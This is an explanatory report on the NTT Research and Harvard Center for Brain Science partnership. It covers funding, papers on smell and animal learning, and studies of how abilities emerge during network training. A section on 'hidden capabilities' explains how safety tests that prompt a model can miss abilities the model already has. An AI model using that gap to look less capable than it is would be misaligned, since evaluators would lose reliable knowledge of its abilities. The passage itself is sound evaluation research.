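# The partnership between NTT Research and Harvard's Center for Brain Science on the physics of intelligence

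## How the partnership is organized: contract, resident group and gift

NTT Research is a basic-research company that the Japanese telecommunications group NTT opened in Silicon Valley in 2019. Since 2021 it has worked with Harvard University's Center for Brain Science (CBS), an interdisciplinary center that studies how neural circuits develop, give rise to thought and behavior, and fail. The partnership has three parts: a five-year research contract for joint work on animal behavior, a resident group of NTT scientists at Harvard led by the physicist Hidenori Tanaka, and a gift from NTT Research's charitable foundation that pays for postdoctoral fellows hired by Harvard. The contract's announced subject was neurobiology, but the resident group has published mostly on artificial intelligence, and people on both sides now call their shared subject the "physics of intelligence."

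### The physics of intelligence

"Physics of intelligence" means the use of physics methods (controlled experiments, simple models, mathematical laws) to study how brains and AI systems learn and behave. The AI systems here are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training repeatedly makes small changes to those weights until the network's outputs on example data are close to the right ones. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next.

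Tanaka studies such systems at a brain center largely for practical reasons. In NTT Research's announcement of the gift (2024), Tanaka describes AI systems as "more accessible to testing and measurement than the human brain." An experimenter can read every weight in a network, save a copy at any point in training, change one feature of the data and retrain the network from the start. Nobody can do that with a person, and even in a mouse, researchers record only some of the neurons.

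The larger stated aim, however, is to find mathematical principles that hold for both natural and artificial intelligence. Being able to measure artificial networks easily does not show that such principles exist. A pattern found in many of these networks might result from how engineers build and train them, and might not occur in animals. Showing that a principle is universal therefore also requires evidence from brains, which is a fair argument for doing the work at a neuroscience center.

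Venkatesh Murthy, the neurobiologist who directed CBS when the two sides made their agreements, made a more modest case in *New Fellowship Program with Center for Brain Science*, a notice from Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology. He argued that many recent advances in AI rest on clever engineering and empirical observation, and that interest in explaining them analytically is growing. Since physics-style approaches have explained many natural phenomena, it seemed reasonable to him to try them on intelligence. He did not claim to know where this would lead. In *Harvard Center for Brain Science Receives Up to $1.7 Million Gift*, an article in *The Harvard Crimson*, Chae, Djerdjerian and Fields quote him asking, "How do you explain intelligent behavior in equations or in physics terms?"

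Kazu Gomi, the president and chief executive of NTT Research, compared AI to the steam engine, an invention that opened a new field of physics. NTT Research (2025) repeats the comparison when describing the methods of Tanaka's group. Engineers had working engines before physicists had thermodynamics, and the theory later helped people design better machines. The group borrows its method from experimental physics. It builds a small setting that it can control completely, then observes step by step how an AI system learns and predicts there. The setting is often a synthetic task, an artificial training problem whose structure the researchers choose so that they can trace what a network learns and when.

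### The research agreement of 2021

The joint research agreement began in fall 2021, and the partners announced it in January 2022 as a five-year project. Harvard Office of Technology Development's *Collaboration with NTT Research to advance computational neurobiology* (2022) describes the project as a study of how animals keep their behavior flexible when they navigate. Murthy led the project at Harvard as principal investigator. His counterpart at NTT was Gautam Reddy, a research scientist in the company's Physics and Informatics Lab (PHI Lab).

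Murthy and Reddy had already worked together on how smell receptors in the nose respond to blends of odors. Before joining NTT, Reddy was an independent postdoctoral fellow at a Harvard center for mathematical biology and developed theory there about how animals follow scent trails. The contract gave the work the two scientists had begun at Harvard a corporate sponsor and a five-year term.

The partners planned to study animals and hoped that AI would benefit from the findings. They expected to produce a quantitative account of how animals track trails, along with the basic elements of strategies that work reliably in a changing world. Murthy's laboratory could record from or image many individual neurons while an animal performed a task, which would let the team investigate what the neurons were computing. The partners also expected the work to yield biologically inspired ideas for reinforcement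 learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The investigators had in mind systems that also learn their own internal description of what they perceive.

NTT's interest fits the PHI Lab's other work, which is building unconventional computing hardware, much of it optical. The lab's director, Yoshihisa Yamamoto, hoped that the project would yield "animal-inspired algorithms" for use across NTT's research. Murthy called the brain an extremely efficient computational device. In Harvard MCB's *Murthy Lab to Collaborate with NTT Research, Inc. on Biologically-Inspired AI Algorithms*, he spoke of extending his laboratory's studies of mice to navigation algorithms for intelligent agents in general.

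Harvard filed the announcement under "sponsored research," the usual label for work that an outside body pays a university to do. NTT presumably covered at least part of Harvard's costs, but Harvard announced no sum. Each side employed its own lead scientist. The contract set the research question, and the two leads could decide how to pursue it. This form of agreement was routine for the PHI Lab, which by April 2024 had others of the same kind with seven other universities and NASA's Ames Research Center.

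The work led to papers by Reddy and Murthy on smell and animal training. By the time of the 2024 gift, Reddy, NTT's original lead scientist, had left for an assistant professorship at Princeton, well before the contract was due to end. In its 2024 announcement, NTT Research also described the contract more broadly, as shared research into "natural and artificial intelligence." That phrase fits the partners' work by then better than it fits the navigation project they announced in 2022.

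### NTT scientists at Harvard

Most of that broadening came from the second part of the partnership, the resident group. In March 2022, two months after the contract became public, Tanaka's group physically moved from NTT to CBS for what Tanaka's personal web page calls "an industry-academia collaboration." The group was then the Intelligent Systems Group of the PHI Lab, which Tanaka had joined in 2020 after a Harvard doctorate in applied physics and a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford. CBS made Tanaka an associate in 2022, but NTT remained the employer. The web page gives Tanaka's title as group leader, "NTT Research at Harvard University."

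NTT pays the resident group's salaries, and Tanaka, an NTT manager, leads its research. Harvard provides affiliations and daily contact with neuroscientists and psychologists. The group's papers are mainly about how abilities form while a network trains and how language models learn from their prompts. The two institutions also overlap in the careers of the group's members.

Maya Okawa contributed to an experiment at the particle-physics laboratory CERN while earning a master's degree in physics at the University of Tokyo. Okawa then received a doctorate in computer science from Kyoto University in 2022. NTT Research listed Okawa as a PHI Lab scientist in residence at CBS in 2024 and as an NTT research scientist in 2025. Okawa's personal page, which has a Harvard street address, lists the job as research scientist at the CBS-NTT program, a name that came into use with the 2024 gift. These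 titles seem to describe one position, in which Okawa is employed by NTT and works at Harvard.

While finishing a doctorate at the University of Michigan, Ekdeep Singh Lubana was an intern at the PHI Lab and an affiliate of CBS. By April 2025 Lubana was a postdoctoral fellow of NTT Research. Supervision also crossed institutional lines. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, places the postdoctoral work at CBS in its profile *Ekdeep Singh Lubana* and names Tanaka and the AI researcher David Krueger as joint advisors. It also lists Lubana among the 2024 winners of its Buterin Fellowship, so NTT may not have been the only funder of this work. Lubana seems to have moved on since. By August 2026 the profile *Ekdeep Singh* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share AI models, showed an affiliation with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings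 of neural networks.

Core Francisco Park began a physics doctorate at Harvard in 2019 and worked on subjects ranging from maps of dark matter to the tracking of neurons in a moving worm. Park's *cv* lists four doctoral advisors, including Tanaka, an NTT employee. According to *CFPark CV*, Park began working with Tanaka and Lubana in February 2024 and interned under Tanaka at NTT Research from July to September. Park was still a Harvard student that year, and in November became a candidate for a fellowship paid for with NTT money.

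### The gift and the fellowships

The third part is the gift that funds that fellowship. On April 11, 2024, NTT Research announced that the NTT Research Foundation, a nonprofit with US charitable status, had made a gift to establish a fellowship program in the physics of intelligence at CBS. The gift ran for two years, and the foundation could renew it for up to three more. Chae and colleagues put it at more than $300,000 a year, and the total over five years could exceed $1.7 million. Even payments would come to about $340,000 a year, or roughly $680,000 for the two years the foundation committed to. The fund can support two postdoctoral researchers as well as technology, facilities, travel and guest speakers. Murthy said that a large part would go to the fellows.

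Harvard "retains full control over the administration of the fund," according to NTT Research's announcement. Harvard Gazette's *Gift establishes new program in physics of intelligence* follows the company's text closely but omits that sentence. In its version, Gomi refers to a "free gift," while the company's version has only "gift." Universities commonly distinguish gifts, which don't require them to deliver anything specific, from sponsored research, which pays for a described project. The foundation's money appears to be a gift in this sense, and the 2021 contract appears to be sponsored research.

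The way Harvard recruited fellows is consistent with the assurance. In autumn 2024 it advertised for up to two, with review of applications starting October 20. It promised "substantial independence," asked candidates for a two-page statement of their own research interests, and required explicit links to neuroscience and cognitive science. The fellows would belong to CBS and do some teaching and mentoring of Harvard students. Applicants could send questions to Murthy or Kenneth Blum at their Harvard addresses. The advertisement lists no one at NTT as a supervisor or contact, though the positions were contingent on funding.

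Two groups of people use the program's name. The fellows are Harvard researchers whom the center pays from the gift. Tanaka, Okawa and Lubana also gave the "CBS-NTT Program in Physics of Intelligence" as their Harvard affiliation while NTT Research counted them as its own staff, so an affiliation with the program doesn't prove that the gift paid someone's salary. Sources differ on Tanaka's role. According to the World Economic Forum's biography *Hidenori Tanaka*, he leads the program. According to *Hidenori Tanaka*, a profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, he leads a group within the program on the science of AI for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Most likely, Tanaka leads the research of the NTT scientists who work under the program's name, while Murthy's center controls the fund and appoints the fellows.

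Park is the only fellow whose name is easy to find in public sources. In a talk as a candidate on November 26, 2024, Park proposed treating AI as a "model system of intelligent phenomena," much as biologists treat the fruit fly as a model for other animals. An undated Harvard University page, *Core Francisco Park*, from the laboratory of another of Park's doctoral advisors, lists Park as a CBS-NTT Postdoctoral Fellow. It is unclear whether Harvard filled the second position.

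The gift's first two years, counted from its announcement, ended in April 2026. The contract began in fall 2021 and was planned to last five years, until fall 2026. Neither side appears to have announced a renewal of the gift or an extension of the contract. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that either is ending, since the fellowships started later than the gift and institutions often extend these arrangements without a press release.

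### Company money and the choice of questions

NTT chose Harvard for the gift through "some bidding process," Gomi told Chae and colleagues, in which the company got to know the professors and laboratories at each institution. It was looking for people "in line with what we think and what we dream of." Gomi said the extendable term was meant to leave room for innovative work without much pressure to return a product quickly.

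Because Harvard controls the fund, NTT cannot, under the announced terms, choose the fellows or tell the center how to spend the money. But NTT chose the recipient before Harvard's control began, and a company that chooses a recipient because they already share an outlook has less need of those powers. By April 2024 NTT also knew CBS well, having held a contract with it for more than two years and kept its own scientists there for two.

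The renewable term is harder to judge because a two-year commitment that may be extended by three gives researchers time, as Gomi said, but also lets the donor review the results after two years and stop. Whether a center would adjust its choices to please the donor at that point depends partly on how much it needs the money. At $340,000 a year, the gift is enough for two fellows and some expenses, but not for running a center. The sum is trivial for NTT, since the group reported an annual research and development budget of $3.6 billion, about ten thousand times as much.

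Tanaka told the same reporters that industry funding makes it possible to recruit doctoral students flexibly from physics, neuroscience, psychology, engineering, computer science and applied mathematics. This is plausible, since the field has no department of its own, but it also lets an NTT group leader help shape who enters the field. Park had worked with Tanaka for most of a year before applying to Harvard for the fellowship. Nothing suggests that the center chose Park for any reason but merit, but a formally independent post still went to someone who had trained partly in the donor's own group.

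NTT's influence is clearest in the resident group, because the company employs those scientists and can set their direction. The contract fixed a subject that both sides had agreed on, while the gift left the choice of projects to Harvard and its fellows. Nearly all the public statements about NTT's influence come from participants, who would have little reason to publicize friction.

### The 2025 reorganization

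On April 10, 2025, NTT Research took Tanaka's group out of the PHI Lab and made it an independent unit, the Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group, with a core team of Tanaka, Okawa and Lubana. The new name narrowed the subject from intelligence in general to artificial intelligence, and the announced mission focused more on the company's concerns about trust and safety. The group would study the mechanisms of AI so that developers could build ethics in from the start and rely less on patching models after training. It would also continue building controllable experimental settings and try to repair trust between people and AI systems. The plan still included studying brains, partly because they use so little energy compared with language models.

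NTT said the group would continue to collaborate with CBS under Murthy and with Reddy at Princeton, and that it planned to work with Surya Ganguli of Stanford, one of Tanaka's former advisors. NTT credited the original vision of a physics of intelligence to the collaboration with CBS. But it still described the joint research agreement in the announcement as the PHI Lab's, so the contract and the group that does most of the AI research at Harvard were now in different parts of the company. By mid-2026, NTT Research called the group a laboratory on its web page *PAI Lab*. There, the company still credits CBS for the founding vision but describes the present collaboration only as one with "leading academic researchers."

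### Which papers belong to the partnership

Because people move between the institutions and use several affiliations, a list of everything Tanaka or NTT has published would overstate what the partnership has done. For example, the first of the group's contributions listed in the 2025 announcement is a widely cited algorithm for pruning neural networks, which means removing connections they don't need. Tanaka published it in 2020 with colleagues at Stanford, before the contract with Harvard existed.

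A workable rule is to count a paper as the partnership's if CBS and NTT authors wrote it together, or if an NTT author lists CBS or the CBS-NTT program as an affiliation. Reddy's papers with Murthy meet the first condition, and a paper on which Okawa lists the program as an affiliation meets the second. The rule cannot establish which budget paid for a given result, since authors often list an affiliation without saying what it funded.

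Park (2026), *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, is a borderline case. The paper, which studies what networks learn from geometric questions about cities, lists CBS, the CBS-NTT program and Prior Computers. Park is the sole author, so there is no coauthor from NTT. The paper fails both tests, and it is better to treat it as a probable product of the fellowship than as joint research.

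## Research on smell, animal training and neural recordings

In its April 2024 announcement of the gift to Harvard, NTT Research listed four papers on brains and animal learning. Reddy wrote three, one alone and two with Murthy and others, on smell, sudden learning and the training of animals. The fourth, by Tanaka and researchers at Stanford, describes a faster way to fit artificial networks to recordings of neurons.

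### Odor signals from the nose and from the cortex

The olfactory bulb is the first part of the brain to receive signals about smell. Each sensory neuron in the nose carries one type of odor receptor and sends its signals to the bulb, which passes them on to the piriform cortex. The cortex also sends many nerve fibers back to the bulb. *Distinct information conveyed to the olfactory bulb by feedforward input* (Zak, Reddy, Murthy and colleagues, 2024) compares the information those fibers carry with the signals that arrive from the nose.

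The team gave mice 16 single odorants and 84 mixtures of 2, 4, 8 or 12 of them. A protein in the neurons glowed more brightly when the cells were active, and the researchers recorded the glow through a microscope. For the mixtures, they imaged 475 sensory neurons and 784 boutons, the small swellings where the returning fibers contact cells in the bulb.

Mixtures with more ingredients activated more of the sensory neurons, although each added ingredient had less effect than the one before. The boutons' average activity was about the same whatever the size of the mixture. Among the sensory neurons, two large mixtures that shared at least three quarters of their ingredients produced more similar patterns of activity (an average correlation of 0.77) than two that shared less (0.63). Among the boutons, the corresponding figures were 0.48 and 0.46, which did not differ reliably. The cortex therefore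 sends back a signal of roughly constant size, in which closely related mixtures are about as distinct as unrelated ones.

The two streams also differed when the researchers raised the concentration of a single odorant. The sensory neurons' responses grew stronger and then leveled off. Many boutons responded most strongly within a particular range of concentrations and more weakly above it. The share of active boutons stayed about the same.

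To explain this rise and fall, researchers built a model with 400 input channels from the bulb and 5,000 cortical neurons. Each cortical neuron receives input from a random set of about a tenth of the channels, minus inhibition from a shared pool of other cells. That pool adds up the activity of all the cortical neurons and inhibits them only when the total passes a threshold. At low concentrations, inhibition is negligible, so cortical activity rises with the input. Activity drops once inhibition begins. But inhibition has a maximum, so at very high concentrations the input increases more than inhibition does and activity rises again. The model's sensory neurons lack this inhibition, so their activity only increases with concentration.

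The team offers the model as a plausible explanation and does not claim to have found the circuit. They applied it only to concentration, though inhibition that depends on total activity could also help even out the response to mixtures. The recording conditions also differed, with the sensory neurons recorded in anesthetized mice and most of the boutons in awake ones. When the team repeated the single-odorant test on boutons under anesthesia, each bouton was about as selective as before, but fewer responded to each odorant. It may matter more that none of the mice had a task to perform. *Projection-specific Routing of Odor Information in the Olfactory Cortex* (2025) describes pronounced changes in the cortical neurons that project to the bulb as mice learn to tell odors apart.

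### Why learning can look sudden

Reddy's solo paper starts from a Caltech experiment described in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Mice roamed for seven hours in a dark maze whose corridors forked six times. Half of the 20 mice were thirsty and could find water at the end of one corridor. At least half the animals abruptly switched from wandering to running straight to the water from distant parts of the maze, sometimes well after they had first found it.

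Such a jump seems to conflict with reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen choices a little at a time. As Reddy showed in *A reinforcement-based mechanism for discontinuous learning* (2022), gradual learning can produce it anyway. The simulated learner in his model keeps a value for each choice at each fork, and a higher value makes that choice more likely. After every move, a standard learning rule updates the value:

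new value = old value + α × (value of the next step − old value)

Here α sets the speed of learning, and at the goal the reward replaces the next step's value. Because the only reward is at the goal, the last fork gains value first, then the fork before it, and so on back to the start. Reddy calls this a "reinforcement wave."

While the wave travels, the learner still reaches the goal by detours, but it rarely takes the direct path, which requires the right choice at every fork. Suppose the path has six forks, and the learner chooses correctly 12 percent of the time at an untrained fork and 95 percent at a trained one. It takes the direct path on about 1 percent of attempts with four forks trained, 9 percent with five, and 74 percent with all six. Although training moves back one fork at a time, the share of direct runs stays low for a long time and then jumps. Each fork also changes quickly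 once it starts to change, because the learner makes a choice more often as its value rises, which raises its value further.

For tasks in which the learner starts out unlikely to choose correctly, Reddy derived the speed of the wave:

v = r / (r + e^|ε| − 1)

Here r is the size of the reward and ε is the learner's initial leaning, which is negative when the correct choice is less likely. Speed is measured in forks per 1/α attempts. With r = 12, a learner that begins with a 12 percent chance of choosing correctly (ε = −2) has a wave speed of 0.65. If the initial chance is 2 percent (ε = −4), the speed falls to 0.18.

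If a wave is moving back from the water, as the theory proposes, direct runs from far away should become common later than those from nearby, whereas a sudden understanding of the whole maze would make both common at the same moment. In the existing Caltech mouse data, longer direct runs did become common later, which favors the wave. However, Reddy illustrates the delay with only two mice and concludes only that the experiment cannot rule out direct learning from rewards. The simulated learner also differs from a mouse in ways that simplify the problem, since it returns to the start after each reward and can already tell all the corridors apart when it begins. The maze's layout also affects the learning curve, which was smooth when the simulation used a grid with many equally good routes.

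NTT Research (2023) promoted the paper with a statement from Yamamoto that the findings would advance understanding of "how we reason, solve problems and gain insight." That claim goes well beyond the experiment, which studied thirsty mice in a maze, although Reddy compared the mice's jump in performance to sudden learning in artificial networks. The paper lists both NTT and CBS as his affiliations but credits Harvard programs for the funding.

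### Training by moving between easier and harder tasks

Reddy and Murthy next applied this account of learning to animal training. Trainers usually teach a complicated routine by rewarding simple versions first and then requiring more, rather than waiting for the animal to perform the whole routine by chance. This practice is called shaping. In *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, Tong, Iyer and colleagues used an algorithm as the trainer. They credit the joint research agreement with supporting the work, which they posted as a preprint in 2023 and published in *PLOS Computational Biology* in 2025.

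The experimenter first ranks versions of a task from easiest to hardest and sets a target success rate for the full task. Training then runs in a loop:

1. The teacher algorithm chooses a difficulty level.
2. The student attempts the task a fixed number of times at that level.
3. The teacher receives a record of successes and failures, and nothing else about the student.
4. From this record it estimates the recent success rate and whether that rate is rising or falling, then raises, lowers or keeps the difficulty.

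The obvious strategy is to move up one level whenever the student does well enough, but this can cause extinction, the fading of a learned behavior when rewards stop. After each step up, the student still performs the part it knows but fails at the new part, so it gets no reward. The failures weaken the last action it had learned and then the earlier ones, in a wave like the one that built them up. In simulations of a routine with several actions, this strategy failed completely when an untrained student had less than about a 15 percent chance of getting each action right.

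For example, a dog might be learning to roll, fetch and sit, in that order, from a teacher that moves to a harder level at 80 percent success. The dog rolls and fetches correctly nine times in ten, so the teacher asks for the full routine. The dog rolls and fetches but seldom sits, and it succeeds once in the first ten tries and not at all in the next ten. Because success is low and falling, the teacher goes back to rewarding roll and fetch before the dog stops doing them. When those are reliable again, the teacher returns to the full routine. This time the dog happens to sit twice in ten tries and then four times in the next ten. Its success rate is still far below 80 percent but improving, so the teacher stays at that level.

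Tong and colleagues derived this rule from a more demanding planning method, which estimates the student's hidden state and searches through possible lesson plans. A teacher using this method repeatedly returned to easier tasks, and the researchers condensed its behavior into a short decision tree. The tree performed about as well as the planner on a ten-action routine. It beat four earlier algorithms that choose whichever task the student is improving on fastest. In a preliminary extension, the teacher could also adjust the size of each step in difficulty.

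The preprint includes no test on live animals. It states that the algorithms "can be readily deployed on real animals," and the method suits them, since a trainer can see whether a mouse succeeded but not what it has learned. However, the simulated student in the routine task is fully described by its learned values, initial leanings and learning rate, and it never gets tired or loses interest in the reward. Murthy's laboratory trains mice, so a natural next experiment would be to compare the method directly with an ordinary training schedule.

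### Trail tracking and the aims of the 2021 agreement

The shaping paper also comes closest to the subject the partners chose in 2021. The researchers trained a neural network to follow an odor trail across a flat surface. At each step, the network received a small image of its recent path and odor readings, then turned left, turned right or went straight. It got a reward only at the far end of the trail. The trails in the six difficulty levels differed in length, curvature and number of gaps.

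The network learned nothing without a series of easier tasks. The adaptive teacher got better results than the step-by-step teacher or one that chose levels at random, and it needed no new tuning. The trained network tended to follow the edge of the trail, and at gaps it moved in widening loops until it found the odor again. The researchers left a detailed analysis of this behavior to later work. They got similar results on a second task, in which the network had to find a target from occasional cues.

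These papers provide only part of the account of trail tracking that Harvard's Office of Technology Development had announced. The loops are a strategy an animal might use, but the researchers did not compare them with the paths of real animals. The smell study used real neural data, but from mice that were not navigating. Reddy's maze paper analyzes animals finding their way, but they were another laboratory's mice and were looking for water. The partners had planned to combine neural recordings with navigation, but none of the three papers does so.

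The other aim, finding ideas for artificial reinforcement learning, fared better. The adaptive teacher, a usable method that came from thinking about animal training, works on artificial learners. The evidence is narrow, since on the two navigation tasks the researchers compared the method only with the step-by-step and random teachers. Reddy's maze model gives the learner a complete internal description of its surroundings at the start, so it does not address how a learner forms its own, which is another of the partners' interests. In 2023 he said he hoped to study that problem next.

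### Fitting networks to recorded neurons

*CORNN* (Dinc, Shai and colleagues, 2023), the paper from Tanaka's side, offers neuroscientists a tool meant to speed up the fitting of recurrent neural networks, whose units feed signals back to one another, to recordings of brain activity. Each unit stands for one recorded neuron, and the fit adjusts the connections until the units' activity matches the data. Researchers can then study the fitted network for clues to what the neurons compute, or use it to predict the effect of stimulating particular cells. With existing methods, fitting a large recording could take days.

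CORNN saves time mainly by simplifying the fitting problem. Older methods often let the network run freely and then trace its errors back through many time steps. CORNN gives the network the recorded activity at one moment and trains it to predict only the next. It also replaces the usual squared error with a measure that makes the problem convex, so the fitting can't get stuck in a false minimum. The fit then splits into a separate problem for each neuron. Because these problems have nearly the same curvature, the program can do the slowest calculation once and reuse it for all of them. Convexity guarantees the best fit only for one-step predictions, so researchers still need to test whether the fitted network behaves like the original over longer periods.

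In 2024, NTT Research described CORNN as an algorithm "based on recorded neural activity in mice" that trained networks 100 times faster than traditional approaches. The paper's summary gives the same speed, and in one test with 5,000 units, neuroscientists' default method was about 10,000 times slower than CORNN. However, every test in the paper used activity from simulated networks rather than mice, and the authors leave real recordings to future work. NTT's phrase may come from a hypothetical experiment in the paper, in which researchers image 3,000 to 4,000 neurons in mice for half an hour and CORNN fits the data in under a minute.

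In the simulations, the method worked well despite missing data. In one case, Dinc and colleagues fitted a network to only 500 of 5,000 units, with some of the timing wrong. The fitted network still reproduced the activity of those 500 units, even after a disturbance that was not in the data used for the fit. It did not accurately recover the connections between them, and they warn against reading a fitted network as a wiring diagram of the brain.

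The paper has little connection to Harvard. Only Tanaka listed CBS, alongside NTT. Dinc, Shai and Mark Schnitzer were all at Stanford, and Dinc had been an intern at the PHI Lab. The paper doesn't address trail tracking or reinforcement learning, but a fast way to model large recordings could help with the planned navigation studies. Researchers would first have to convert real recordings into the firing rates that CORNN needs, then show that CORNN works on this data after an experiment and, later, during one.

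## How abilities form while a network trains

Most of the resident group's papers study artificial networks themselves rather than using them to analyze brain recordings. The group wants to know why a network gains an ability when it does, and why some abilities appear abruptly after long stretches with little visible progress. Researchers call this sudden appearance emergence, whether it comes with more training, more data or a larger model. Emergence is also a practical problem for regulators, because risk-based rules for AI rely on someone being able to predict a system's abilities.

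### The synthetic-task method

It is hard to identify what causes an ability to form in a commercial language model. The training data are too large and tangled to trace an ability to particular examples, and retraining the model with one change would be very expensive. The group's synthetic tasks avoid both problems. The researchers generate data from a few features, such as color and size, train a small network on some combinations and hold back the rest. They record when each ability appears, then repeat the training with one property of the data changed, such as how often blue objects occur. If an ability now appears later, they can attribute the delay to that property.

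Three 2024 papers on Tanaka's publication list use the method to study how networks combine skills, reason in steps, and change with fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller dataset). The group's best-known work on when abilities form began with pictures of circles and triangles.

### Why combined abilities appear suddenly

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Each of the 5,000 training images showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, and had a three-digit label specifying these attributes. The training set covered only four of the eight possible combinations: large red circles and the three that differ from these in only one attribute. The researchers tested whether the network could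 produce the other four.

The network learned combinations of shape, size and color in order of their distance from the training data. Shapes and sizes were roughly right by the fourth pass through the data, but until about the tenth pass the colors leaned heavily toward red, the color of most training images. Blue objects one attribute away from a training class appeared around the twentieth pass. Small blue triangles, which differ from every training class in at least two attributes, appeared suddenly around the fortieth pass.

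A picture of a small blue triangle is correct only if its shape, color and size are all correct. If errors in the three are independent, the success rate for the whole picture is the product of the three separate rates. When each rate is 0.5, the whole picture is correct 0.125 of the time, and when each is 0.9, it is correct 0.73 of the time. Raising each rate from 0 to 0.5 therefore adds only 0.125 to the overall rate, while raising each from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 0.6, so steady progress on the parts looks like a jump in the whole. The effect is stronger with more parts. With ten, raising each rate from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the overall rate from 0.001 to 0.35. Direct runs in Reddy's maze model stayed rare for the same reason until the learner had mastered nearly every fork.

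The combined score is a product, so it also can't exceed the lowest of the three attribute scores. In the experiment, the network learned color most slowly, which kept the combined score low until late in training. An average of the three scores would have risen smoothly, but Okawa and colleagues consider an average deceptive because a red triangle is wrong when the label specifies a blue one.

They also worked out a simple model of the timing. Suppose a network has a chance *p* of acquiring each basic ability at each training step and never loses one. After *t* steps, the chance that it has all *n* abilities is

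P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If p is 1 percent, a network needs 230 steps to have a 90 percent chance of learning one ability, 335 for three and 454 for ten. The required time grows slowly with the number of abilities, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 combinations. Long training could therefore produce many new abilities in a short period. The calculation holds only if the basic abilities develop independently, which is easier to arrange with colored shapes than with a language model's skills.

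The delay creates a fairness problem. When an attribute is rare in the training data, the network needs far more training to use it in new combinations, even after it reproduces the training examples perfectly. A developer who stops then will have a generator that handles common attributes well but fails on rare ones. Okawa and colleagues saw a similar delay when they trained a generator on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrity faces. Women outnumbered men in the data, and the ability to produce male faces developed later, especially for combinations of gender, expression and hair color far from those in training. The researchers advise developers to continue training beyond the first convergence, which means paying for more computation when the model's fit to its training data, the usual measure, gives little reason to continue.

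More training does not always correct a network's errors. In a dataset designed to be difficult, one label value appeared only with small triangles, and the network produced small triangles when the label specified small circles. Fine-tuning on the missing combinations did not fix this, and some of the fine-tuning overwrote what the network had already learned.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

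Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that a network can form an ability well before it produces correct pictures, the sign of ability used so far. They trained an image generator on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested it on small blue ones.

To follow its progress, they used what they call concept space, a graph with one axis for each concept in the data. Here the axes are color and size, and each point shows how accurately the generated images match the label on both. As training continues, the points trace a path. The second new term is concept signal, which measures how much an image changes when the value of one concept changes:

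σᵢ = |∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ|

The process G turns a list of concept values, z, into an image. Greater contrast between the red and the blue strengthens the color signal, and a larger gap between the two sizes strengthens the size signal. In the experiments, the network learned concepts with stronger signals faster.

The signal also affected which errors the network made as it learned. When size had the stronger signal, a label for a small blue circle first produced small red circles, which the network had seen in training. The path then turned sharply toward blue. Neither the training loss (the error that training reduces) nor the ordinary accuracy curve showed clearly when this turn happened.

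Park and colleagues suspected that the network could already control color and size separately at the turn, although ordinary labels still gave wrong images. They tried two other ways of getting a small blue circle. In one, they exaggerated the color in the label, changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). In the other, they added or subtracted the components of the network's internal activity for particular concepts, such as "blue." Both methods worked in all five training runs from about 6,000 steps. With ordinary labels, some runs took about 8,000 steps and others never succeeded.

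Neither method worked before the turn, so the interventions themselves probably did not supply the ability. A transplant experiment supports this reading. The researchers put the label-processing component of a fully trained network into copies from earlier in training, and those copies produced the right images from about the point when the other two methods began to work. The last stage of training seems mainly to connect the label to an ability the network already has.

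The gap widened when Park and colleagues made the labels incomplete by removing the word "red" from half of those for red triangles. When they tested the network on blue triangles, exaggerated labels gave perfect accuracy after about 1,000 training steps, but ordinary labels still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

This matters for safety tests that prompt a model to do something dangerous and record whether it succeeds. In the circle experiment, such a test would have missed the ability for about 2,000 steps, and in some runs for all of training. A failure under ordinary prompts is therefore evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Testers who want to claim that the ability is absent should also try unusual prompts and, where they have access, changes to the model's internal activity.

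The experiment gives some reason to trust this kind of test, because several methods all failed until the ability formed. But the researchers knew which ability they were looking for and could identify the internal component for blue. Someone testing a large model for an unfamiliar danger may have neither advantage. Park and colleagues do cite a similar case in large language models, which did poorly on several tasks in a standard benchmark until researchers prompted them to reason step by step.

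### Predicting emergence with percolation

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues tried to predict when an ability will appear. They first had to defend the idea that emergence is real. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo had argued that emergence is an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring, and that progress looks smooth when models get partial credit. The product rule for shapes is partly compatible with this argument because it allows every part to improve gradually.

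Lubana and colleagues reply that partial credit can measure the wrong thing. If the correct sum is 21, a score based on the average error per digit rates 22 and 11 as equally good, though 22 is much closer. This example shows that some smooth scores are uninformative, but not that every jump is genuine. Their better evidence is that sudden changes appeared in several measures at once, including the loss, which is not an all-or-nothing score. They propose using "emergence" only when several tasks improve abruptly together because the network has learned a structure that all of them need.

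Their test used an artificial language with two such structures. One was a grammar that arranged nouns, verbs, adjectives and other parts of speech into sentences. The other was a set of rules about which words belong together, so that a man could walk but a telephone could not. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. The researchers trained a small GPT-style network on three tasks: writing sentences freely, unscrambling sentences, and writing sentences that contained given words.

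Learning went through three phases:

1. Within about 100 training steps, the network's sentences were grammatical.
2. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy at matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects rose from almost zero to perfect. Soon afterward it improved suddenly on the other two tasks, mainly for sentences that did not depend on descriptions.
3. After roughly 10,000 steps, it began to improve at matching entities with descriptions. Memorized pairs could account for an accuracy of 20 percent at most, but the network reached 30 to 35 percent, so it must have inferred pairs that it had not seen.

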